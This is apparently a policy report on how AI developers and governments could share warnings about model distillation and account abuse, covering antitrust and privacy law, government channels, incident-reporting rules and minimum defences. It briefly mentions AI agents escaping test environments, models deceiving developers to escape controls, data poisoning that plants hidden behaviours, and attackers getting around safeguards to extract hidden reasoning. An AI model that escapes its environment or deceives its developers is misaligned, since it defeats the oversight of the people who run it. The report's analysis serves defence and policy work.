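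Companies can also request a business review letter, in which DOJ states whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Lent and Schwartz (2026) report in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* that the department relaunched these letters in July and a month later withdrew one it had given the company Institutional Shareholder Services in 1987. A letter is therefore not a permanent guarantee, but that one lasted 39 years, and even a few years would be enough for AI companies to build an exchange and find out whether it works.

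A bipartisan bill in Congress would have NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST doesn't enforce antitrust law, so its advice could improve companies' defences without protecting them from a lawsuit.

### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies may disclose about their customers if they carry, store or process communications for the public. It protects the content of communications most strictly, which for an AI provider would mean prompts and probably the model's answers. CNAS considers it unsettled how the Act applies to sharing across a whole industry.

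One exception allows a provider to disclose content when this is necessary to protect its own rights or property. It plausibly covers provider A sending prompts to provider B to find out who defrauded A. A's case is weaker if it sends the same prompts only to help B avoid an attack, because the exception refers to the rights or property of the provider making the disclosure.

The Act is much more lenient about records other than content, such as names, payment details and network addresses, which a provider may generally give to anyone except a government body. The main risk for two private companies is therefore in sharing prompts. To send its customer records to the FBI, A needs a legal order, the customer's consent or one of the exceptions.

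CNAS asks for guidance confirming that companies may exchange account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. This confirmation matters most for hashed prompts, because a fuzzy hash such as BinaryShield's preserves some of the prompt's meaning, so a court might decide that the hash is still content. CNAS accepts that guidance could clarify the existing exceptions but not add to them. A provider may also have promised customers more privacy in its contracts than the Act requires.

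### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes both problems for the information it covers. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists an antitrust exemption among the Act's protections and stresses that it applies "notwithstanding" other laws. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the Act also shields companies from liability for monitoring their own systems and for disclosing personal information related to a threat. The information they give the government is exempt from public-records requests.

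Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Act also does not permit boycotts, price-fixing or the exchange of customer lists.

It is hard to say whether the Act covers the abuse of paid accounts. It protects the exchange of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". A threat is, roughly, an unauthorised attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the information on it. Congress excluded conduct that only breaks the terms of a consumer service. On a plain reading, the Act would apply to the main kinds of abuse as follows.

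| What the attacker does | Likely to count as a cyber threat? |
|---|---|
| Uses stolen access keys | Yes, because the access is unauthorised |
| Gets around a safeguard to extract hidden reasoning | Probably, because this defeats a security measure and exposes confidential information |
| Comes back under a false name after a ban | Arguable |
| Pays under its own name and trains a model on the answers | Probably not |

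Most of the distillation traffic that Anthropic has described came from fraudulent accounts, so it belongs in the table's "arguable" row or the row above. A company's lawyers may refuse to rely on an arguable reading, because the company would lose both the antitrust exemption and the privacy protection if a court disagreed.

Congress has also made the Act hard to rely on by renewing it for only months at a time. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed during the government shutdown that followed. A spending law revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed an extension to 30 September. Another stopgap extended it to 11 December.

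As of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force but expires in six days. The House's defence bill would extend it through 2035, but that extension is not yet law. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network. On 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that negotiations were continuing and that the text might come out over the weekend. Until the text is released, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it will contain the long extension.

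A long extension alone would not settle the status of distillation. The House bill adds a definition of AI, but the other changes MeriTalk describes concern the use of AI for cybersecurity and faster sharing with the government. None of them deals with people who abuse AI accounts.

The lapses may have done less damage than the industry feared. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the first lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing. Established exchanges can probably survive a short gap, especially since Congress made the February renewal retroactive. A new exchange between AI companies is more vulnerable, because the companies' lawyers have to approve its design before sharing has become routine.

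### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to an American provider when it serves people in the EU. Email addresses, payment cards and network addresses are usually personal data, and hashing them doesn't change this for a company that can still match the hash to a customer.

Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis for sharing personal data. The most promising is a "legitimate interest", which the provider must weigh against the interests of the person concerned. The regulation's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples, so a provider can probably justify telling another about a payment card used for dozens of false accounts. Sending the full conversations from those accounts would be much harder to justify.

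B also normally has to tell people that it has received their data, unless telling them would defeat the purpose of using it. If B bans someone through a fully automated process and the ban has serious consequences, that person may be entitled to a human review. The GDPR also restricts the handling of data about criminal offences, so A would be wiser to report that an account used a false name than to call its owner a fraudster.

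EU competition law resembles American antitrust law, but authorities don't have to prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official emphasised this when discussing pricing algorithms, where an exchange of information can be enough. Pricing is very different from fraud prevention, but the example shows that AI companies can't avoid the law merely by making their exchange voluntary and informal.

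A banking precedent is more encouraging. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice accepted, in principle, a register through which Spanish lenders shared information about borrowers' debts. It set three conditions: the market must not be highly concentrated, the register must not reveal which lender supplied the information, and lenders must be able to join on equal terms. A closed exchange among a few very large AI companies would struggle to meet the first and last conditions. Admitting smaller providers and removing the sender's name from warnings would help, although without the name recipients would find it harder to judge how reliable a warning is.

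### Whether distillation is illegal

Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) disputes the frequent claim by companies and politicians that distillation is theft. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, Sokhansanj finds that none of the main kinds of intellectual property fits distillation well. Copyright requires a human author, and an AI model isn't one. Copying a model's answers doesn't by itself copy a patented method, and the leading developers haven't claimed that it does.

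Trade-secret law looks more promising because developers keep their models secret, but Sokhansanj concludes that a trade-secret claim against distillation, as the developers have described it, is still very unlikely to succeed. A company can claim a trade secret only in information it makes reasonable efforts to hide, and anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary answers. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, an appeals court let a company sue over the mass copying of insurance quotes from its website, but Sokhansanj says that case differs because it involved a proprietary database and allegedly copied software code.

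That argument has weakened since July 2026. Sokhansanj conceded that the answer would change if copyists could obtain a model's full private reasoning, but saw no evidence of this. The campaign that OpenAI disrupted in September, however, extracted protected reasoning. Because developers deliberately hide this material, they now have a better case, at least for campaigns of this kind.

The way copyists get access is easier to challenge in court. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits access without authorisation. The Supreme Court interpreted it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and merely breaking a service's terms generally doesn't violate it. However, Sokhansanj thinks evading a ban with false accounts or somebody else's credentials might. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other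 people's details to get past a public website's login. CNAS adds that false credentials may amount to wire fraud, and payments connected with such offences to money laundering.

This somewhat helps companies that want to share warnings, because the most useful evidence of fraud is records of names, payment cards and returns after a ban, which American law lets two companies exchange more easily than prompts. Company A is also on safer ground in saying that it is protecting its "rights or property" under the Stored Communications Act if it points to fraud against its own service than if it claims to own its model's answers.

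A ban by provider A doesn't make the customer's access to provider B unauthorised. B has to investigate and cut off the accounts itself. A customer who then returns to B under a new name is in a much worse legal position. A warning from A can prompt B to start investigating months earlier.

### Why a company may keep a warning to itself

Clearer law would not remove the commercial reasons for silence. A warning exposes the sender's failure. If provider A tells provider B that someone extracted a million answers before A noticed, B learns that A's defences were poor, and A's customers may learn it too if the warning leaks. A may also lose revenue, because abusers often pay for their usage and because mistakenly reporting a legitimate customer damages A's relationship with someone B would gladly serve.

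Free riding is another reason to hold back. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that can learn from each other's spending on security. It finds that each company spends less when it shares, because it gets part of its protection from the others. All the companies can still be better off, but each is tempted to take the others' information and withhold its own.

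Suppose that attacks cost a company 100 ÷ (1 + s), where s is its level of protection, and that each unit of protection costs 1. A company on its own keeps its total cost lowest by buying 9 units. It then loses 10 to attacks and spends 9 on protection, for a total of 19.

Now suppose A and B share what they learn, so that each also benefits from half of what the other buys. Each then needs to buy only 6 units, because the other's 6 provide 3 more. Both are as well protected as before, but the total cost to each falls from 19 to 16. If B accepts A's warnings but sends none, A has to buy all 9 units again, while B needs to buy only 4.5.

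| | Total cost to A | Total cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company shares | 19 | 19 |
| Both companies share | 16 | 16 |
| Only A shares | 19 | 14.5 |

B gains 1.5 by withholding its information, while A gets nothing from the exchange and has no reason to continue. If A also stops sharing, both are back at 19. Even when both share honestly, each spends slightly too little because it ignores the benefit its spending brings the other. Their combined result would be best if each spent about 7.5 units.

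A small group can deal with free riding by cutting off members that receive warnings but send none. This is harder when attacks are unevenly spread, because a company that sends no warnings may have nothing to report. The group would have to check whether such a company investigates the warnings it receives and reports the results.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) were more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two companies compete for customers who value security, and sharing security information and spending on security reinforce each other. Sharing is also worth more to larger companies and in markets where products are close substitutes. On that view, competition between AI developers is a reason to share.

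Which result applies depends on what the companies share. If A sends B a finished filter, B no longer has to build one, so the filter replaces some of B's spending. If A sends clues that B's staff have to investigate, those staff become more valuable. Suppose an analyst would cost B $200,000 a year and prevent $150,000 of damage alone, or $300,000 with A's warnings. B would hire the analyst only if it received the warnings. The warnings AI providers need, about payment cards and linked accounts, mostly require this kind of investigation.

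The companies in Gal-Or and Ghose's theory also have a motive to share that AI providers partly lack, because their customers pay more for better security. An AI provider's customers have little stake in whether somebody copies its model. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect providers to share warnings about stolen accounts, which do threaten customers, than warnings about distillation.

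### The danger of a shared blacklist

Critics worry more that the largest AI companies will use safety as an excuse to act together against everyone else than that AI companies will share too little. The dispute became prominent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a limited antitrust exemption so that developers could cooperate on safety. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether the exemption would strengthen the biggest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

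Much of that argument concerned agreements to slow AI development, which would directly limit what companies offer their customers, whereas a warning about a stolen payment card would not. Jonathan Kanter, who ran DOJ's antitrust division under President Biden, opposed an antitrust exemption partly because he thinks the law already allows legitimate cooperation on security. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also rejected an exemption, though many wanted guidance. But Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring such cooperation. Some senators also tried to add an exemption to the defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

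A shared blacklist is harder to defend than a shared warning. If every member of the Frontier Model Forum blocked a small company, which might be a rival of theirs, it could lose access to nearly all the models its competitors use. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. If distillation is that common, a list of suspected distillers could include almost any developer, and the companies that run the list would choose whom to pursue.

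Researchers risk being wrongly blocked because testing a model's safeguards looks much like attacking them. CNAS acknowledges that the servers resellers use, many of them in Hong Kong and Singapore, also carry ordinary business traffic. A filter built on shared network addresses could therefore block many legitimate customers. Developers already make their own decisions to exclude China, but a joint list could also exclude people elsewhere who merely resemble Chinese users.

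The usual advice is to keep the exchange narrow. Mondaq's article advises companies to define precisely how they will cooperate, leave out commercially sensitive information, make decisions independently and consider whom the arrangement might exclude. CNAS would not extend legal protection to the sharing of personal information about legitimate users or business information unrelated to the threat. These rules would keep prices and product plans out of the exchange and make a cartel harder to run.

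They do less for someone who is wrongly on the list. If providers all trust the same warning, they shut a customer out as completely as a boycott would, which is another reason for B to check its own records first. The exchange could also limit its entries to conduct, such as using a false identity or returning after a ban, so that a competing product or a foreign address would never be enough to put someone on the list. An outside auditor could then check how many entries were mistakes and whether competitors, researchers or particular countries appeared suspiciously often. The Frontier Model Forum has not announced such an audit, and without one, the companies its members might exclude have to trust those members to be fair.

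## Exchanges between AI companies and governments

AI companies that compare their records may find that one payment card paid for accounts at three of them, but they usually can't tell who is behind the accounts. An intelligence agency sometimes can, because it may have intercepted messages, informants or reports from allied services, and it can trace rented servers through a chain of front companies. Only the AI companies have records of the accounts and prompts, so the agency normally can't see them.

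In the September 2026 reports, the NSA, CISA and FBI listed the American developers whose models each Chinese company had used. No developer could have worked out that list from its own traffic alone, but Anthropic could count the companies' exchanges with Claude.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe what governments and AI companies could each contribute to a regular exchange. Government agencies would send profiles of attackers, evidence linking an attack to a particular adversary, and alerts about operations under way. Companies would send incident reports, details of new methods, and early signs of a coordinated campaign. Banerjee and Aarne are writing about secret tampering with AI models, but most of these items also apply to the abuse of accounts.

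Suppose provider A gives an agency the network addresses behind 300 fraudulent accounts on its service. The agency recognises two of them as servers of a contractor it has been watching, and sends back 40 other addresses that the contractor rents. A can use these to look for accounts it missed, and so can provider B if the agency shares the list with it. But the agency may refuse to explain how it knows about the contractor, because that could expose an informant, and A and B would then be unable to check whether the list is accurate.

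### US government channels

Several US bodies exchange information with AI companies or plan to, and they deal with quite different things.

| Channel | What it carries | Direction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Warnings about threats involving AI | Both ways | Proposed in July 2025, apparently not open |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Access to models, test results | Both ways | Operating |
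| Memorandum NSTM-4 | Methods and names of foreign copyists | Government to companies | A promise, partly kept in public |
| Partnerships under memorandum NSPM-11 | Threat intelligence, joint tests | Both ways | Due by October, results not public |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found with AI | Both ways, and on to software makers | Operating |
| White House AI task force | Advice on incident reporting | To the president | Report due in early 2027 |

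The Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed the AI-ISAC, which the Department of Homeland Security would run. Cybersecurity Dive noted that every earlier ISAC had served a specific industry. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, said the idea was still in a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had.

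It is also unclear whom the center would serve. Cybersecurity Dive expected it to help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government. Banerjee and Aarne read the Action Plan as proposing a narrower center, for banks, power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure that use AI. Such a center could warn a bank about a new kind of AI-written phishing email, but it wouldn't tell OpenAI which payment cards a banned Anthropic customer had used.

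Developers already let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test their models, sometimes before release, and CAISI tells them what it finds. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Meserole described developers' channels with the government as bilateral, so other developers don't automatically learn of a weakness that CAISI finds in one developer's model.

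The promise that most directly concerns distillation is in NSTM-4, a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised to tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, "including the tactics employed and actors involved", as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The White House also said it would promote wider sharing among the developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Companies can't enforce NSTM-4 because it is only a statement of policy.

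The agencies partly kept this promise with their September advisory, but it came five months later and was public, so the copyists could read it too. The agencies may also have warned companies privately. There has been less progress on the second promise, since the companies still lack the antitrust guidance they asked for.

President Trump issued a firmer order to the intelligence agencies in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the NSA and the heads of defence, energy and national intelligence 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies, partly to protect those companies from distillation. The partners may share threat intelligence, test systems together and vet staff. This arrangement comes closest to what provider A needs, because it includes the agencies most able to identify an attacker. The order doesn't require them to publish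 anything, so outsiders may never learn which companies joined.

The same memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, for example by keeping the power to switch off a model the military depends on. Agency heads may make exceptions of up to a year for purposes that include sharing threat intelligence, but must report them to the White House within 30 days. An agency could therefore keep a threat-sharing contract with a company that is in a dispute with the administration.

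#### Gold Eagle

In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI models find in software. AI companies take part, but the clearinghouse covers software flaws rather than attackers, so a list of 300 fraudulent accounts would be outside its scope.

The clearinghouse is meant to address the volume of reports. If five companies' models scan the same free software library, its volunteer maintainers may receive five reports of one flaw, along with others that turn out to be wrong. Engineers from industry and government work together to decide which flaws are real and which to fix first, according to Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. CISA and the Treasury launched software for this in August. It checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Valid reports then become cases on the platform CISA already used to tell software makers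 about flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says participation is voluntary.

Some cases involve both a flaw and an attacker. If A bans someone who used its model to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software, A could report the flaw to Gold Eagle so that somebody fixes it. A would still need another channel to warn B about the person.

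#### The task force without CISA

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). It has 120 days to report. Under its charter, it will reportedly consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

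The last item could produce an enormous number of reports, because people constantly try to jailbreak the large models. Most attempts fail, and if A had to report all of them, officials would struggle to find the few that matter. Meserole had advised Congress in June to favour useful information over volume. A duty limited to attempts that succeeded and exposed something dangerous would be much more useful.

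The task force set up three subcommittees, including one on incident reporting and response, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). On 12 November, members discussed national standards under which developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) noted that the official statement did not specify whether reporting would be voluntary.

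The announced task force did not include CISA. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without the agency the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. CISA runs the government's automatic exchange of threat indicators and already knows many of the companies involved. In the spring, the administration planned for CISA to help the Treasury set up the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. That was a step down from its central role in warning about software flaws, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). CISA may still contribute through its parent department, DHS, which the task force is supposed to consult.

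### A new center or the existing ones

Banerjee and Aarne want DHS to create an AI-ISAC for the companies that build and host AI models. They propose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as members, together with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The NSA, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would represent the government. They consider the Frontier Model Forum's agreement useful but insufficient, because the government isn't part of it and it gives members no legal protection.

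They also want DHS to create a safe harbor so that companies can share information about attacks specific to machine learning without risking antitrust liability. One such attack is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents that teach a model a hidden behaviour. In research they cite, 250 documents were enough to do this, so a warning about a few poisoned websites could be valuable to every developer. But DHS doesn't enforce antitrust law, so Congress would probably have to enact the protection.

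Meserole, the Forum's director, would rather build on existing relationships. In June 2026 he advised policymakers to make sure current channels can handle information about the most advanced models. The IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, had already objected to the Action Plan on similar grounds. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued that AI is one tool among many and that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing. It also pointed out that nothing now prevents the government from sharing what it knows about AI threats.

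Both organisations would lose influence to a new center. The IT-ISAC's comparison with phishing also fits attacks carried out with AI better than attacks on AI providers. A bank can treat an AI-written phishing email much like any other, but few other companies share the problem of a developer facing distillation.

A new center would not necessarily make the exchange simpler. The companies on Banerjee and Aarne's list belong to eight corporate groups. If each dealt separately with four agencies, they would need

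8 × 4 = 32

arrangements, compared with 12 if all eight groups and all four agencies joined one center. But suppose the Frontier Model Forum represented its six members. The agencies would need four arrangements with the Forum and eight with xAI and Oracle, which is also 12.

The case for a new center therefore depends on whether it would admit companies that the Forum leaves out and offer protection that the Forum can't. The AI-ISAC is still a draft, so it can't yet do either. Agencies that want to warn developers now would do better to start with the Forum and contact xAI and Oracle directly. Congress could still create something more durable later.

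#### AI as critical infrastructure

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, proposed that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. There are now 16 such sectors. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that designation gives a sector's companies federal help, often free, including incident response and threat intelligence. The proposed sector would include the leading models, the data centers that run them and the makers of AI chips.

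The non-profit's main argument is that so many other industries now depend on a handful of models that one attack could affect several industries at once. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, thinks the government will eventually cover at least the leading models, either as a new sector or within an existing one. He also predicted that departments would fight over which of them should lead. The space and cloud industries have asked for the same status without getting it.

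Designation as critical infrastructure would give agencies a stronger reason to warn AI companies, especially about spies trying to steal a model or disrupt a data center. It might do less about customers who copy a model through ordinary accounts, since that doesn't interrupt anyone's service. It could also bring new duties, because a 2022 law requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The final rules had not taken effect when ExecutiveGov described them early in 2026.

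### Duties to report incidents

Europe and California already require some AI developers to report serious incidents. Australia is drafting its own rules.

| Rule | What developers must report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
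| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Australia's plan | Incidents in which AI agents act without permission | The organisation affected and the Australian Signals Directorate | Not yet settled |

A voluntary EU code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". Developers that sign it promise a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

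SB 53 covers four kinds of incident. The first is death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, and the second is death or injury after the developer loses control of one. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model's help with a biological weapon. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

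Most of the abuse that providers want to warn each other about falls outside these rules. DeepSeek's 12 million exchanges with Claude caused no deaths and involved no theft of model weights, so SB 53 would not require a report. Even when a report is required, it goes to a public authority, and neither law obliges that authority to warn other providers.

Australia's plan differs usefully in that it would require developers to tell the victim as well as the government. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reports that the government hoped to introduce the legislation before the end of 2026. OpenAI had apologised to Australia for unauthorised access to a system and for being slow to report it.

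OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' escapes from test environments weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Companies evidently don't volunteer all their bad news, so there is a good case for requiring them to report at least the worst of it.

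### How a duty can discourage voluntary warnings

The Frontier Model Forum worries that companies will tell competitors less if a voluntary warning can lead to trouble with a regulator. Suppose that provider A gains 10 by telling other companies about a near miss, because they will warn it in return, and spends 2 on staff time. It comes out 8 ahead. Now suppose a regulator can obtain the warning, which raises the chance of an investigation by 20 percentage points, and an investigation would cost A 50. The expected cost is

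0.2 × 50 = 10,

so A would lose 2 by sharing and keeps quiet.

If the law clearly required A to report the near miss, the regulator would learn of it whether or not A warned anyone else, so sharing would add nothing to A's legal risk and A would again gain 8. Reporting duties therefore discourage voluntary sharing most when companies can't tell whether an incident falls under them. A company may even avoid investigating an odd signal, because SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when it discovers the incident.

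The White House task force wants developers to report incidents, but they might hesitate because one of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the FTC. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the safety of their products, according to ASPI. Without clear limits, a company could reasonably fear that a candid report to the task force would end up in the FTC's case.

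Lawmakers can reduce this fear by keeping reports confidential, as California does by exempting SB 53 reports from public-records requests. They can also stop regulators from using a voluntary warning as evidence against its sender, while leaving them free to find the same facts in the company's own records. If regulators couldn't do that, a company could protect itself from punishment by sharing every embarrassing document.

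American aviation has used a version of this since 1976. Pilots send reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names before passing on the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. CAISI could fill NASA's role for AI, since it has technical staff and cannot punish developers.

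Congress is considering a narrower arrangement for distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced in April, would have the government set up a voluntary, confidential way for developers to report copying. The government would also publish a list of the foreign companies responsible, Just Security reports. Developers would have a reason to take part, because their reports could lead to sanctions against those who copy their models. They would also want to know what happens to their information, and Meserole asked Congress for clear rules on when the government may make it public.

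### Alerts across borders

An attacker can use an American model through a server in Singapore to harm someone in France, so a purely national exchange will miss part of the evidence. In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

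Those absences limit the alerts' usefulness. Google is a leading developer and a large cloud host, and the American agencies hold much of the intelligence about who runs distillation campaigns. The alerts also cover only serious incidents, so a warning about fraudulent accounts might not qualify. Still, the Paris Call could help a smaller country that has no agreement with a developer and would otherwise learn of an incident from the press.

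In August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter urging governments to coordinate their defences against AI-powered cyberattacks, share intelligence and provide money. They predicted that such attacks would become far more widespread within months. According to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*, the signatories did not say how much money they wanted. They mainly wanted to protect everyone else from AI-powered attacks, but governments could use the same intelligence-sharing channels to warn developers about people abusing their models.

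### What governments could learn about users

People tell AI models about their illnesses, debts and political opinions. An exchange that helps governments catch people who misuse these models could also let officials learn about ordinary users without a warrant.

The risk depends on what information is shared and whether it goes to or from the government. Reports of software flaws and CAISI's test results needn't contain anything about users, but lists of suspicious accounts do, and most people on them may be innocent. In the earlier example, a very accurate indicator flagged 90 attackers and about 1,000 other people. If A sent the whole list to an intelligence agency, those 1,000 people could face something worse than losing an account, such as being questioned at a border, and might never find out why.

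Warnings from the government to a company can raise legal problems too, although they seem safer because no user's data leaves the company. If officials supply names and the company searches its records for them, it may be searching on the government's behalf. A US appeals court dealt with a similar problem in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). The internet company AOL had automatically matched an image in a customer's email to known child abuse material and forwarded the email to a national clearinghouse, whose analyst opened it. The court held that the clearinghouse had acted as a government body or its agent, so the constitutional limits on searches applied. An AI exchange that works too closely with officials could be subject to the same limits.

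NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies from using American AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". They may still use it for surveillance the law permits, and US law protects foreigners abroad much less than Americans. The 2015 sharing law also lets the government use the information it receives to prosecute some other crimes, including identity fraud and espionage.

Companies can limit the risk by sending less. A could start with network addresses and hashed card numbers, and hold back names and prompts until the agency recognises something and obtains a legal order. Within a month, the agency could delete whatever it didn't recognise. Companies could also publish how many accounts they reported each year and how many proved abusive. If they reported 50,000 accounts and confirmed abuse in 500, the public would know that 99% of the reported accounts had not been confirmed as abusive.

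## Common minimum defences and what they cannot reach

A warning helps only a provider that can act on it. If provider B keeps no record of its customers' payment cards, it can't search for the ones that provider A reported. If it deletes its traffic records every night, it can't check whether it received the attackers' prompts last week. And if nobody at B reads the warning, the attackers' accounts stay open.

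Some researchers and members of Congress therefore want a baseline of minimum defences for every provider. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that smaller developers, cloud platforms and routers lack the expertise to protect themselves and that their weaknesses endanger the whole industry. That is plausible, but the best-documented case involved a large company. When Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable, it moved to another leading American developer's model, which a baseline for small companies alone would not have covered.

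### What a baseline might contain

The proposals are short on detail, but the attacks of 2026 suggest six items.

| Defence | What a provider would do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Customer verification | Confirm who is paying before allowing heavy use or access to dangerous capabilities | Attackers buy false or stolen identities |
| Rate limits | Cap the number of requests per account per day | Useless against someone who needs a single answer |
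| Monitoring | Look for shared prompts, cards and timing across accounts | Honest researchers can look like copyists |
| Record keeping | Keep traffic long enough to search it after a warning | Stored prompts can leak |
| A contact for warnings | Name a team that has to reply within a set time | The team needs the power to suspend accounts |
| Duties on routers | Identify customers and help developers tell them apart | Attackers can run routing software themselves |

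Rate limits and verification work much better together. The number of accounts an attacker needs is

accounts = requests per day ÷ daily limit per account.

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 each. If unverified accounts could send only 100 requests a day, the same campaign would need about 30,000 accounts. At $1 per account, that would cost $30,000, a trivial sum for a company like Alibaba. If verification raised the price of a convincing false identity to $20, the accounts would cost $600,000, and Alibaba would have to pay that again after every mass ban.

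A router could attach a permanent label to each customer's requests without revealing the customer's name. A developer could then see, for example, that 5,000 suspicious prompts came from one customer, and block only that customer. According to CNAS, routers currently give the companies that run models no technical way to stop customers who ignore the rules on distillation.

Of the common minimum defences, a contact for receiving warnings takes the fewest resources to set up. Large companies need one too. xAI, for example, sent an automated reply to a report about chemical-weapon instructions.

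Attackers can also learn what to expect from a public baseline, so CNAS advises the government to leave detection methods out of its guidance. A regulator could require a result instead of particular methods. For example, an auditor could open 100 accounts that imitate a known campaign, and the provider would have to find 80 of them within a week. This test would also catch a provider that buys monitoring software but ignores its alerts.

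### Who would write the rules

An IAPS memo proposes that NIST explore a framework of minimum defences covering access, monitoring, prevention and response. NIST would update it regularly, and companies would share indicators through confidential channels. But NIST can't fine anyone, and the memo proposes no penalty for companies that ignore the framework.

The CNAS plan has two tiers. The largest companies would exchange signals in their own forum, while CAISI would publish best practices for smaller developers. These could explain how to verify business customers, limit requests, spot unusual traffic and build the large developers' anti-distillation tools into other products. This advice would also be voluntary.

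Developers can still enforce voluntary standards through contracts. Anthropic, for example, could refuse to supply a router that doesn't meet them. This is probably the quickest way to hold routers to the standards, because it needs no new law. But each developer would have to decide separately, since a joint refusal could look like an illegal boycott.

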